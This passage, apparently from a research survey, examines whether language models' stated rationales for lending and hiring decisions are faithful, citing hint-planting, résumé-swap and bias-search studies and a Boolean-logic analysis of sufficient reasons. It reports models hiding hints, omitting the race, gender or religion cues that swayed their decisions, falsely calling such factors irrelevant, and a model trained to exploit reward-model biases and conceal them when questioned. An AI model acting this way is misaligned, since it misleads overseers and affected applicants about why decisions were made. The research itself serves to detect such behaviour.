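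Suppose this training widens the gap between the scores for "debt" and "missed" from 1 to 4. At a temperature of 1, the chance that ten rationales in a row cite debt rises from 4% to 83%. The lender would see a clear improvement in consistency, but the model can still reject people for their postcode.

How often this happens is conjecture. *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* gives several reasons to expect unfaithful explanations, chiefly that training objectives do not explicitly reward models for reporting their reasons accurately. It adds that human feedback may favour explanations that merely look good, and that the human explanations in the training text are often incomplete or unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly link the plausibility of models' explanations to training for coherent and helpful replies. Neither work measures whether such training makes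 rationales more stable while leaving decisions unchanged. The same network produces the rationale and the decision, so training on one could also alter the other.

There is direct evidence that training can suppress a true explanation, but it comes from a model built for the purpose. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the program that scores replies during training. One bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The training also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, and it then did not disclose them when questioned.

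Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that represented the biases and was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried. For one poem, suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. The model had stopped mentioning the biases, but they still affected what it wrote. Ordinary training has no such deliberate penalty, although it might have a similar effect if raters dislike honest but unflattering reasons.

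*Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* suggests penalising models for explanations that are inconsistent across samples, which could make consistency less useful as evidence of faithfulness. The hope is that the easiest way to avoid contradictions is to reason the same way every time. That could work if the penalty covers what explanations imply about other cases. If it covers only the wording, a model can avoid it by always giving the same reason, whatever its decisions depend on.

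### Stability is evidence only if unfaithful rationales are less stable

Bayes' rule shows how much a stable rationale should change someone's mind. Let F mean that the rationale is faithful, U that it is unfaithful, and S that it stays the same over repeated samples. Then

P(F | S) = P(S | F) P(F) / [P(S | F) P(F) + P(S | U) P(U)]

Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking that faithful and unfaithful rationales are equally likely, so P(F) and P(U) are both 0.5. Suppose also that 70% of faithful rationales are stable and 90% of unfaithful ones are. These numbers are invented. The probability that a stable rationale is faithful is

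(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.80 ≈ 0.44

Seeing the stable rationale should make the reviewer slightly less confident that it is faithful, even though most faithful rationales are stable. If only 30% of unfaithful rationales were stable, seeing it would instead raise the probability that it is faithful to 0.70. At temperature zero, where in principle every rationale is stable, the probability would stay at 0.50.

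The invented numbers assume that faithful rationales are less stable, as in the Lender R example. Lender R's model had two true reasons for a rejection and cited each half the time, whereas a model with one stock reason would repeat it every time. Under these numbers, a rationale that varied would be evidence of faithfulness, with a 0.75 probability of being faithful.

The 90% figure could easily be too high. *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* points out that models learn from writers with incompatible beliefs, so the models may contradict themselves in different contexts. Some models may also switch between several stock reasons. Whether a stable rationale is evidence for or against faithfulness depends on how often unfaithful rationales are stable. Estimating that requires cases where researchers already know what changed the decision, such as hiring and lending experiments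 in which they plant the factor themselves.

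## Experiments in which a hidden factor changes the decision but not the kind of reason given

A researcher who suspects that a lender's model uses postcodes can submit the same application twice, changing only the postcode. If the model approves one version and rejects the other, the researcher checks whether either rationale cites the postcode. One pair isn't enough, because the model might have changed its decision even if the postcode had stayed the same, so the researcher repeats the test on hundreds or thousands of applications. If the versions with one postcode are approved more often and the rationales rarely mention postcodes, the rationales are omitting a factor that affects the decisions.

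In these experiments, the experimenter chooses the edit, whereas in the résumé test by Madsen and colleagues the model proposed it. The test can therefore expose a factor that no rationale has cited, but only if the experimenter thought to vary it.

### Hints planted in exam questions

Turpin and colleagues applied this design to chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The models shifted their answers towards the cue but didn't mention it in their chains of thought. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) reports that, on questions about social groups, the models often justified a stereotyped answer without citing the feature that had prompted it.

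In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint influenced the answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that disclosed it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

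Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates depend partly on how cases are classified. Three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

The results also depend on which text one reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the "thinking" text of open-weight models with their final answers. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the hint appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer, and in another 11.8% it appeared in neither. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. However, the comparison relies on keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.

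Newer models also leave hints out of their explanations. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B. Every model reached 100% when the prompt explicitly asked for disclosure, so the models can describe the hints they omit. This doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a model told to report hints can report one whether or not it affected its answer.

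### Résumés that differ only in name and pronoun

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested a factor that, unlike an obviously planted exam hint, might appear in any real job application. They took 111 real résumés from people in information technology and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Eight models decided whom to interview: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small 24B and three of Google's open Gemma models.

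Earlier studies found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most racial and gender bias. Karvonen and Marks got the same result with short, generic prompts. They then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt still contained one of four anti-discrimination instructions, and the main results average over all four.

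The extra detail brought the bias back. Adding material from Meta's careers page raised Mistral's gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. The largest gap in the main results was 12 points. Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men. Deleting Meta's passages about diversity, which might have explained this direction, made little difference.

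Asking for reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no" with Meta's details in the prompt. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write a chain of thought first, then came back when the prompt also demanded a highly selective choice. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet for this last test, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

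Karvonen and Marks searched the rationales from the biased conditions for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. Neither method found race or gender given as a reason. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet more closely under a slightly less selective prompt, where its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and for female candidates. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés, and none of the reasoning for those résumés acknowledged race or gender. If the 63 cases are independent, this result suggests a true disclosure rate below about 5%.

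In one of these pairs, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé. In both rationales, the strengths are some 20 years of IT experience and a record of leadership, and the concerns are a military and government background and an unpolished résumé. Claude described Williams's skills as "transferable" and considered her worth interviewing "despite some format issues", but wrote that the same concerns about Baker "might not put him in the top tier".

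A reviewer can't use the absence of race from these rationales to judge whether a decision was racially biased, because the rationales omit race about as often when it changes the decision as when it doesn't. The anti-discrimination instructions, which say that race must not affect the decision, may have made the model less likely to mention race.

But were race and gender really what moved the decisions? For the four open models, Karvonen and Marks checked by editing the models' internal activity. On a separate set of invented scenarios, they averaged the activity for each demographic group and took the difference between the averages as a direction, u. During the hiring task, they replaced each activity vector v with

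v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. (They did this for race and for gender together.) The edit makes every candidate look neutral along that direction and leaves the rest of v alone. It reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every case and usually to under 1.

It also reduced the gaps when the résumés gave no names and suggested race only through a college affiliation, such as Howard University or Georgetown. This is good evidence that the models' representation of race drove the decisions. The evidence doesn't cover Claude 4 Sonnet, because the researchers couldn't edit its internals.

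### The same debt ratio for a rejection and an approval

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to look for race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such attributes. A language model reads 30 sample inputs and proposes attributes that might sway a decision. A second model writes two versions of each application, one with more of the attribute and one with less. The model under test reasons about each version and decides. Another model checks whether the reasoning cites the attribute as a justification. It counts dismissing the attribute as "not a factor" as citing it, but not just repeating it from the application.

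Arcuschin and colleagues call an attribute an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions. The decision must flip more often in one direction than in the other, by more than chance would explain, and the attribute must be cited in the reasoning for no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flips. They use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

McNemar's test decides the first condition. It ignores every pair in which both versions get the same decision. If b pairs flip one way and c flip the other, the statistic, in the form given by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, is

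χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs flip, 70 in favour of women and 30 in favour of men. Then χ² = 39²/100 = 15.2, a value this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tries. The effect is the net difference over all pairs, (70 − 30)/1,000, or 4 percentage points. Because Arcuschin and colleagues test dozens of attributes on each model, they set a correspondingly stricter threshold for significance.

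The experiments covered seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3. The tasks used 1,336 résumés for hiring, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. In hiring, typical effects were 3 to 5 points. Five of the seven models had an unstated preference for women, and five had an unstated preference for candidates with names or other cues associated with Black people.

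The search also found attributes nobody had listed in advance. Both Gemma models approved more loans when the applicant wrote formally. QwQ-32B preferred Spanish-speaking candidates for a job that did not require Spanish.

To test the method, the researchers told one Gemma model to apply a bias secretly in 40 configurations and openly in another 40. The search detected 34 of the secret biases and correctly excluded all of the open ones.

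In the leading example, Claude Sonnet 4 judged two versions of a loan application with identical finances, which differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one version, calling the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither rationale cited religion. Over all 2,500 applications, the model approved those from members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

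Other flipped pairs follow the same pattern. In the last four rows of the table, the model rejected the version named first.

| What changed | Fact in both versions | In the rejection | In the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious affiliation (Claude Sonnet 4) | Debt-to-income ratio | Insurmountable | Outweighed by creditworthiness |
| "Caucasian" or "African American" (Claude Sonnet 4) | Income of $156,564 | Suspiciously high for a janitor | A strong income |
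| "Christopher" or "Christina" (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | SAT score of 1130 | A significant hurdle | Perhaps a poor guide to her potential |
| Casual or formal writing (Gemma 3 27B) | Loan is for a vacation | A significant red flag | Outweighed by strong finances |
| Faulty or flawless English (Gemma 3 12B) | Credit score of 584 | Too low to approve | Outweighed by low debt and a stable job |

A score that counts shared concepts would treat the two loan rationales as agreeing, since both cite the debt ratio. But the model weighted the ratio differently in the two versions. The ratio and the other financial facts are the same in both, so they can't explain the difference.

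The debt ratio may still have affected the decision. The model reasons before it decides, so calling the ratio insurmountable could have led directly to the rejection. In that case, the rationale correctly describes the last step but leaves out why the model called the ratio insurmountable this time.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentions demographics far more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The other six models had 30 unverbalized biases between them, and 27 of these did not count as unverbalized biases in Grok. Only 10 of the 27 were excluded because Grok mentioned the attribute. The other 17 were excluded because the attribute had no significant effect on Grok's decisions.

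When Grok mentions a factor, it sometimes denies that the factor mattered. In loan cases it wrote that a demographic detail was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which the checker counts as citing the detail. If the detail shifts Grok's decisions anyway, that rationale is worse than one that omits the detail, because it makes a false claim about the detail.

### Some of the flips are noise

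Arcuschin and colleagues sampled one response per version at a temperature of 0.7. Under those conditions, a model that is undecided about an applicant will sometimes change its decision even if the two versions are identical. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often this happens with models that make clinical decisions. They ran each of 16 invented patient cases ten times without changing anything. For their main model, 8.7% of the pairs of runs produced different decisions, and across six models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

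They also derive how much a real effect adds to this background. Suppose a model approves an application with probability p₀ in one version and p₁ in the other. The expected flip rate is

½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

The first part is the background, the average rate at which each version disagrees with itself. The second part is the square of the effect. If religion raises an applicant's chance of approval from 50% to 60%, the two versions get different decisions 50% of the time. The background alone would be 49%, so counting flips would almost completely miss the 10-point effect.

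The direction of the flips is much more informative. Noise should cause equal numbers of flips in both directions, so the evidence in these studies is the net imbalance. In the invented example, 70 flips go towards women and 30 towards men. If being a woman never hurts a candidate, the 30 flips towards men are all noise. About 30 of the 70 flips towards women would then also be noise, and gender would account for the other 40, although one response per version isn't enough to identify which ones.

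The same uncertainty applies to the loan case and to the Williams and Baker résumés, since either model might have reversed its decision on an unchanged application. A shift of 3.7 points over 2,500 applications is strong evidence that religion affected some decisions, but only weak evidence that it affected any particular one. Religion may have made no difference for most applicants in the study, in which case a rationale that didn't mention it wasn't omitting a factor in the decision.

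An attribute labeled "unverbalized" can still appear in some rationales. In the published example of the preference for Spanish speakers, QwQ-32B lists bilingualism among the candidate's strengths when approving them. The attribute still qualifies because it was mentioned in only 11.8% of cases, below the 30% limit.

A change in wording can also flip a decision regardless of what the change means. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing each edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. With this control, it still finds a significant gender bias on one dataset of biographies. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares name swaps with random word substitutions for the same reason.

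A supplementary experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues suggests the concern is justified. They retested nine hiring attributes on Gemma 3 12B at temperature zero, with three fresh sets of edits for each. The four attributes that the main search flagged, all related to race, gender or Spanish, moved acceptance by an average of about 1.6 points. The five it did not flag, such as willingness to relocate, moved acceptance by an average of about 2.0 points. Employers have good reasons to care about some of those five, so an effect is unsurprising. But the demographic effects on this model were no larger than those of ordinary résumé edits.

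Comparing models strengthens the case for the demographic effects. Excluding Grok, every unverbalized gender bias in the three tasks favoured women, and every unverbalized racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group. Random sensitivity to wording would not produce such a consistent pattern, but a flaw shared by all the edits could. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that confounding factors may influence the apparent direction of the biases.

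### The direction of the bias has changed

Field experiments on human employers usually find discrimination against Black applicants. Gao and colleagues ran the equivalent test on 14 language models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates, who differed only in name, for real job advertisements. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women.

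GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model tested from before 2024, so the evidence for one side of this reversal comes from a single model. GPT-5.4-mini, the newest OpenAI model tested, had no significant gap on race or gender.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the change came from the training that models receive after learning from text. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) supports this by comparing nine models that had learned only from text with 20 also trained to follow instructions. In its regressions, the coefficient for being female rises from 0.025 in the first group to 0.136 in the second, and the coefficient for being Black rises from 0.019 to 0.094. The penalty for being disabled roughly doubles, from 0.035 to 0.072, so the extra training does not favour all disadvantaged groups.

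A reviewer who expected these models to copy human discrimination would have looked for bias in the wrong direction, and would not have discovered the mistake by reading rationales about experience and qualifications. It is less clear whether the latest models still leave race out of their reasons, because Gao and colleagues allowed only one-word answers and the two studies that examined hiring rationales used models from 2025 or earlier.

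The hidden factor can also be the model's own preference. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to choose an activity at random. The models tended to pick what they preferred but rarely said so in their reasoning. They usually described the choice as random, or as their best attempt at randomness.

### A repeated omission is not a repeated reason

The hiring and lending experiments show that models omit the same factor in case after case, but they don't measure repeat consistency, because none of them asks for the same rationale many times. Claude 4 Sonnet might cite Baker's military background as a weakness in one sample and his outdated skills in the next. Its rationales would then score poorly on repeat consistency even though none of them mentioned race. Rationales like these could still be stable, for the reasons given earlier about how models learn to explain.

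A factor can also change the wording of a rationale that doesn't mention it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models judge pairs of summaries and sometimes showed them false labels for who had written each one. They measured how far the explanations moved towards the false label, including when the verdict stayed the same, and report that false labels had a substantial influence.

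Veldanda looked for a similar effect of demographics by giving five models a fixed decision and asking them only to explain it. The explanations differed between groups in length, tone and hedging. But the test was whether the absolute difference between two explanations was greater than zero. An absolute difference can't be negative, so almost any variation in wording would pass.

Repeated sampling would help with both the noise and the missing measure of consistency. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that estimating an effect on a single case takes several runs of each version. If a model approved an application in nine of ten runs with one religion and in two of ten with another, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference for that applicant. The same 20 runs would produce 20 rationales, enough to see how often the model gave the same reason.

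## Varying rationales can all be true when a decision has several sufficient reasons

Lender R rejects anyone who has high debt or missed payments. If an applicant has both, a rationale can cite either one and still be true. The decision is then overdetermined, meaning it has more than one sufficient reason. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever else is true of the applicant.

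### Sufficient, complete and necessary reasons

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, work out the logic for classifiers that take yes-or-no facts and return a yes-or-no decision. Any such classifier is equivalent to a logical formula. Their first example decides on college admissions:

E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W)

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The classifier admits people who passed the entrance exam (E) and who also have good grades (G), have work experience (W), or are not first-time applicants (¬F).

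Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. Passing the exam and having applied before are enough to get him in, whatever his grades and work history. Passing the exam and having work experience are also enough, so his admission has two sufficient reasons. Formally, a sufficient reason is a prime implicant of the decision's formula that is true of the case. An implicant is a set of facts that guarantees the decision, and it is prime if dropping any of those facts would lose the guarantee. Greg's exam result, earlier application and work experience together form an implicant, but not a prime one, because either the application or the work experience could be dropped without losing the guarantee.

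Every decision has at least one sufficient reason. You can find one by starting with all the facts about the applicant, which together guarantee the decision because the classifier uses no other information, and then removing facts one at a time as long as the remaining ones still guarantee it. The reason you end up with can depend on the order of removal. Removing Greg's work experience first leaves the exam and the earlier application, while removing the earlier application first leaves the exam and the work experience.

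The number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of facts. A lender that rejects anyone with at least five of ten warning signs has 252 sufficient reasons for rejecting an applicant who has all ten. Some pairs of these reasons share no warning signs, so two rationales with no overlap could both be true.

The complete reason joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". For Greg it is E ∧ (¬F ∨ W). A fact is necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, as passing the exam does for Greg, and changing one necessary fact by itself always changes the decision. Darwiche and Hirth use the term "necessary reason" only when the necessary facts are also sufficient. Greg has no necessary reason in this sense, but Susan, a first-time applicant with no work experience, does, which is that she passed the exam and has good grades.

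If a classifier is in a suitable form, a program can compute the complete reason quickly even when there are too many sufficient reasons to list. A large language model that reads free text isn't in that form, so researchers have to look for its reasons by editing the input and checking whether the decision changes.

### An applicant with four sufficient reasons

A second admissions classifier takes account of whether the applicant comes from a rich hometown (R):

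[E ∧ ((F ∧ (G ∨ W)) ∨ (¬F ∧ R))] ∨ (G ∧ R ∧ W)

First-time applicants who passed the exam get in if they have good grades or work experience. Repeat applicants who passed it get in if they come from a rich hometown. Anyone with good grades, work experience and a rich hometown gets in whether or not they passed the exam.

Scott passed the exam, has applied before, and has good grades, work experience and a rich hometown. He has four sufficient reasons:

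- the exam, his earlier application and his hometown
- the exam, his grades and his hometown
- the exam, his work experience and his hometown
- his grades, his work experience and his hometown

A model that cited one of these at random each time would always give a true reason, but its rationales would have an average overlap of only about 0.59. Lender H, which repeats a false rationale, scores a perfect 1 on the same measure.

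All four reasons include Scott's hometown, the only fact necessary for his admission. An applicant from a poorer town who matched him in every other way would be rejected. Darwiche and Hirth treat the hometown as a protected feature, one that should not affect the decision, and prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. A rationale citing Scott's exam and grades would sound reasonable, as would one citing his exam and work experience, but both would omit his hometown.

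Robin has the same profile as Scott, except that Robin is applying for the first time. Two of Robin's five sufficient reasons leave out the hometown, so the decision is unbiased. Swapping the hometown on Robin's application, as the hiring experiments swap names, would not change the decision. But the other three reasons include the hometown, and Darwiche and Hirth prove that this is enough to show that the classifier will make a biased decision about another applicant.

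In Robin's case, varying rationales would be more useful than stable ones. A model that always cited the exam, the first application and the grades would give a true reason, but readers would not learn that hometowns matter. If it chose among the five at random, at least one of ten samples would almost certainly mention the hometown.

### Removing a fact and keeping a fact

Removing a stated reason to see whether the decision changes may not distinguish a false rationale from a true one. If the applicant with high debt, two missed payments and the wrong postcode pays off the debt and nothing else changes, both lenders still reject the application. Lender H does so because it decides on postcode, although it always cites debt. Lender R, whose rationale is true, does so because of the missed payments. A score based on deleting one cited fact at a time, like the ablation score that Bolla and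 colleagues use, would be zero for both.

Removing one fact at a time detects only necessary facts, and Lender R's decision has none. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2021) illustrates the general pattern with the formula (x ∨ y) ∧ z. When all three variables are true, changing only x or only y leaves the formula true, but changing both makes it false.

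A retention test instead keeps the high debt and makes everything else favourable, with no missed payments and a good postcode. Lender R still rejects the application, while Lender H approves it. Debt is therefore a sufficient reason for R but not for H. The same test on the missed payments gives the same result.

If the debt and the missed payments are both removed, R approves the application and H still rejects it, so this test also distinguishes the lenders. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) uses "necessary reason" for a minimal set of facts like this one, where changing all of them reverses the decision. This differs from the 2020 definition. Under the 2022 definition, Scott has four necessary reasons: his hometown; his exam and grades; his exam and work experience; and his earlier application, grades and work experience. Lender R's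 rejection has one, the debt and the missed payments together, though neither is necessary alone.

Joint removal can reverse a decision even when neither fact is sufficient on its own. Suppose a lender rejects only low-income applicants who have debt or missed payments. Removing both problems from a low-income applicant's record reverses the rejection. But a high-income applicant with the same debt still gets the loan, so debt is sufficient only when income is low. The retention test would reveal this dependence on income.

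With retention, the difficulty is deciding what counts as "favourable". In the classifier that admits Scott, a first application helps some people and hurts others. With only the exam and a rich hometown, a repeat applicant gets in and a first-time applicant doesn't. With only the exam and good grades, the first-time applicant gets in and the repeat applicant doesn't. When facts interact like this, a full test has to try every combination of the other facts, which means 1,024 versions for ten yes-or-no facts.

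### Three ways for varying rationales to be true

Lender R applies a single rule with several sufficient reasons. Varying rationales can also be true if a model reaches its decision differently in different runs, perhaps examining only the applicant's debts in one and only the payment record in the next.

Third, each rationale might give only part of a larger reason. If a model rejects only people with both high debt and missed payments, those two facts together make one sufficient reason, but one rationale might mention the debt and another the missed payments.

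All three models could cite debt in half of their rationales and missed payments in the other half. To tell the models apart, a lender would have to edit the application and run each version many times. The table gives the percentage of runs that would end in rejection, with Lender H for comparison.

| What the model decides on | Debt removed | Debt kept, all else favourable | Debt and missed payments both removed |
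|---|---|---|---|
| Debt or missed payments (Lender R) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Debt in half of runs, missed payments in the other half | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Debt and missed payments together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode (Lender H) | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Real results would be harder to interpret, because a rejection rate of 50% could also mean that the model is undecided about the edited application. The lender would have to check whether the rejections came from the runs that examined the facts still on the record.

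Partial reports are the most worrying of the three because the missing part may matter most. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) describes a classifier that gives loans to employed people who are male or own property. It rejects Alice, who is employed but rents her home. The sufficient reason is that she is not male and does not own property.

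A rationale that cited only Alice's lack of property would pass the removal test, since she would get the loan if she owned her home. But a man who rents would also get the loan, so the rationale is incomplete. It would fail the retention test, because the classifier approves the loan when the applicant still lacks property but everything else, including the applicant's sex, is favourable.

### Always naming the same one of two reasons

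If Lender R's model cited debt every time and never mentioned the missed payments, its rationale could be called unfaithful or just incomplete. Darwiche and Hirth define "because" strictly: a decision is made because of certain facts only if those facts are the complete reason. By that standard, "because of the debt" is wrong for Lender R, and no single set of facts can follow "because" in Greg's case.

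Everyday usage is looser. When rain and a power cut would each have stopped a match, people who say it was cancelled because of the rain don't usually mean that it would have gone ahead without the rain. On this reading, the debt rationale is faithful but incomplete.

The omission can still do harm, because an applicant who hears only about the debt may spend two years paying it off, apply again and get another rejection. The applicant needs to know that the lender would reject them even if their debt were low, because of the missed payments. Darwiche and Hirth's procedure for checking such "even if" statements is to change the debt, work out the complete reason for the new decision, and see whether that reason is the missed payments.

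A model might also cite the more respectable reason when several apply. For example, it could reject people for high debt or for their postcode, and always cite debt when both reasons apply. Those rationales would all pass the retention test. Changing the postcode would not reverse any of those decisions, so an experiment restricted to people with high debt would find no bias. An auditor would learn more from applicants with little debt, because when the model rejects them it must either cite the postcode or give a false reason.

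### A sufficient reason may not be the operative one

The tests so far show whether a reason would have been enough for the decision, not whether it produced the decision. The philosopher Donald Davidson drew a similar distinction for human action in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. In one of the paper's examples, a driver raises his arm when approaching a turn. He knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, but this doesn't establish why he raised his arm, since he might have been waving to a friend.

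Davidson holds that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. Speaks (2004), in course notes titled *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, says the main argument for this view is that it has no real alternative. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength*, however, argues that causes alone don't explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another. The causal view also needs some reasons to be stronger than others, and its opponents can use that idea too. The dispute matters less for language models, since what produced a model's output is a causal question whichever side is right about people.

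Cases of pre-emption, in which one cause produces an effect before another can produce the same effect, make the distinction clear. Two programs could both follow Lender R's rule. The first always checks both the debt and the payment record, and rejects the application if either is bad. The second checks the debt first, rejects the application immediately if the debt is high, and opens the payment record only if the debt isn't high.

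When an applicant has both problems, the second program never checks the missed payments. They are still a sufficient reason for rejection, as the retention test would confirm, but a rationale that cited them would be unfaithful because they played no part in the decision. If Lender R's model worked this way, the five rationales that cite debt would be faithful, but not the five that cite missed payments.

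We can't tell these programs apart by editing the application, because they make the same decision on every application. If we remove the debt, the second program opens the payment record and still rejects the applicant. Liu and Lorini note that a classifier in their logic has only inputs and an output, so questions about the chain of causes between them do not arise. Darwiche and Hirth calculate sufficient reasons from a diagram that makes the same decisions as the original classifier but may reach them by different steps, so these reasons describe the rule and not the process that applies it.

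A chain of thought could create this kind of pre-emption. If a model works out that the debt is too high and recommends rejection before it considers the payment record, the debt probably led to the recommendation. A later rationale that cites the missed payments would then give a reason that could have supported the rejection but wasn't used. A model that answers immediately may have no such order, since it can process both facts in parallel.

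An applicant who wants to know what to fix should hear about the missed payments even if the program never used them. But someone investigating whether the model reports its own decisions accurately needs to know which reason produced the decision.

A rationale can cite a real cause of a decision and still misdescribe how it led to the decision. Speaks quotes a later example of Davidson's, in which a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His wish caused him to let go, but he did not do it on purpose. A lending model could go wrong similarly if it rejected long applications and long lists of debts made applications longer. Removing the debts would reverse the decision, but a rationale saying that the model rejected the application because the applicant could not afford the repayments would be false.

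### Invented reasons vary too

A model that bases its decisions on postcode can vary its rationales exactly as Lender R's model does, so variation is not evidence that the rationales are faithful, and each cited reason needs a separate test.

Suppose ten rationales for rejecting an applicant cite debt five times, missed payments three times and a short credit history twice. In retention tests, the model rejects applicants whose only problem is debt and applicants whose only problem is missed payments, but approves those whose only problem is a short history. So eight of the ten rationales cite a sufficient reason. The other two may be inventions, or they may report part of a larger reason. It would take further tests to tell which.

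A rationale can give a sufficient reason that the lender's written policy doesn't list, so comparing the two isn't enough to tell whether the rationale is true. Suppose the policy is to reject secured loans if debt is high and unsecured loans if there are missed payments, and an applicant for a secured loan has both problems. "High debt and missed payments" is a sufficient reason for the rejection because it would be enough for either kind of loan, although no line of the policy lists the two together. Darwiche and Hirth warn that some methods miss reasons like this because they list only enough prime implicants to reproduce the classifier's decisions.

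### Different models can have different reasons

Several reasons for a decision within one model are easy to confuse with different explanations from several models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews research on models that perform about equally well but behave differently. A group of such models is called a Rashomon set. Studies often find that the importance of each feature varies between models in the same set.

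In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) trained five kinds of model to predict 10,000 simulated credit scores, which came from a known formula with four features. All five had low error. In the formula, credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use) matters slightly more than delinquencies. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features, ranked them in that order for three of the models and in the reverse order for two. The features were nearly tied, at 25 and 24, so the disagreement is small, but it arose in about the easiest case possible.

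Li calls an explanation faithful if it matches the true relationships in the data. An accurate report of a model's decision can be unfaithful by this definition, because it must include any mistake the model made about the data.

Different models can reach the same decision for different reasons, but this does not show that varying rationales from a single model are all true. Suppose a lender trains one model that rejects people for debt and another that rejects them for missed payments, and both reject the same applicant. If the lender uses only the first model, "missed payments" is a false explanation of the decision, even if the second model is accurate.

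## Whether a model's outputs can establish that a rationale is faithful

If a program rejects loan applicants who have high debt or missed payments, editing an application can't reveal whether the program checked both facts or stopped at the first. Parcalabescu and Frank make a broader version of this argument about the usual tests of faithfulness, which change the input or the chain of thought and then check whether the model's outputs are still consistent. A model could pass by producing its answers and explanations through separate processes that happen to agree, perhaps without even sharing parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that such tests measure only self-consistency, which they consider necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

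Even the claim that a faithful rationale must pass such tests needs some care, because Lender R's rationale is true but fails a deletion test. A failed test may only mean that the experimenter drew the wrong prediction from the rationale.

### Tests of the same model disagree

Nobody knows the true reasons behind a real model's answers, so researchers can't check a faithfulness test against them. Parcalabescu and Frank checked whether the existing tests agree with one another. They ran the tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table gives the percentage of examples that each of three models passed on e-SNLI. This task involves determining whether one sentence follows from another.

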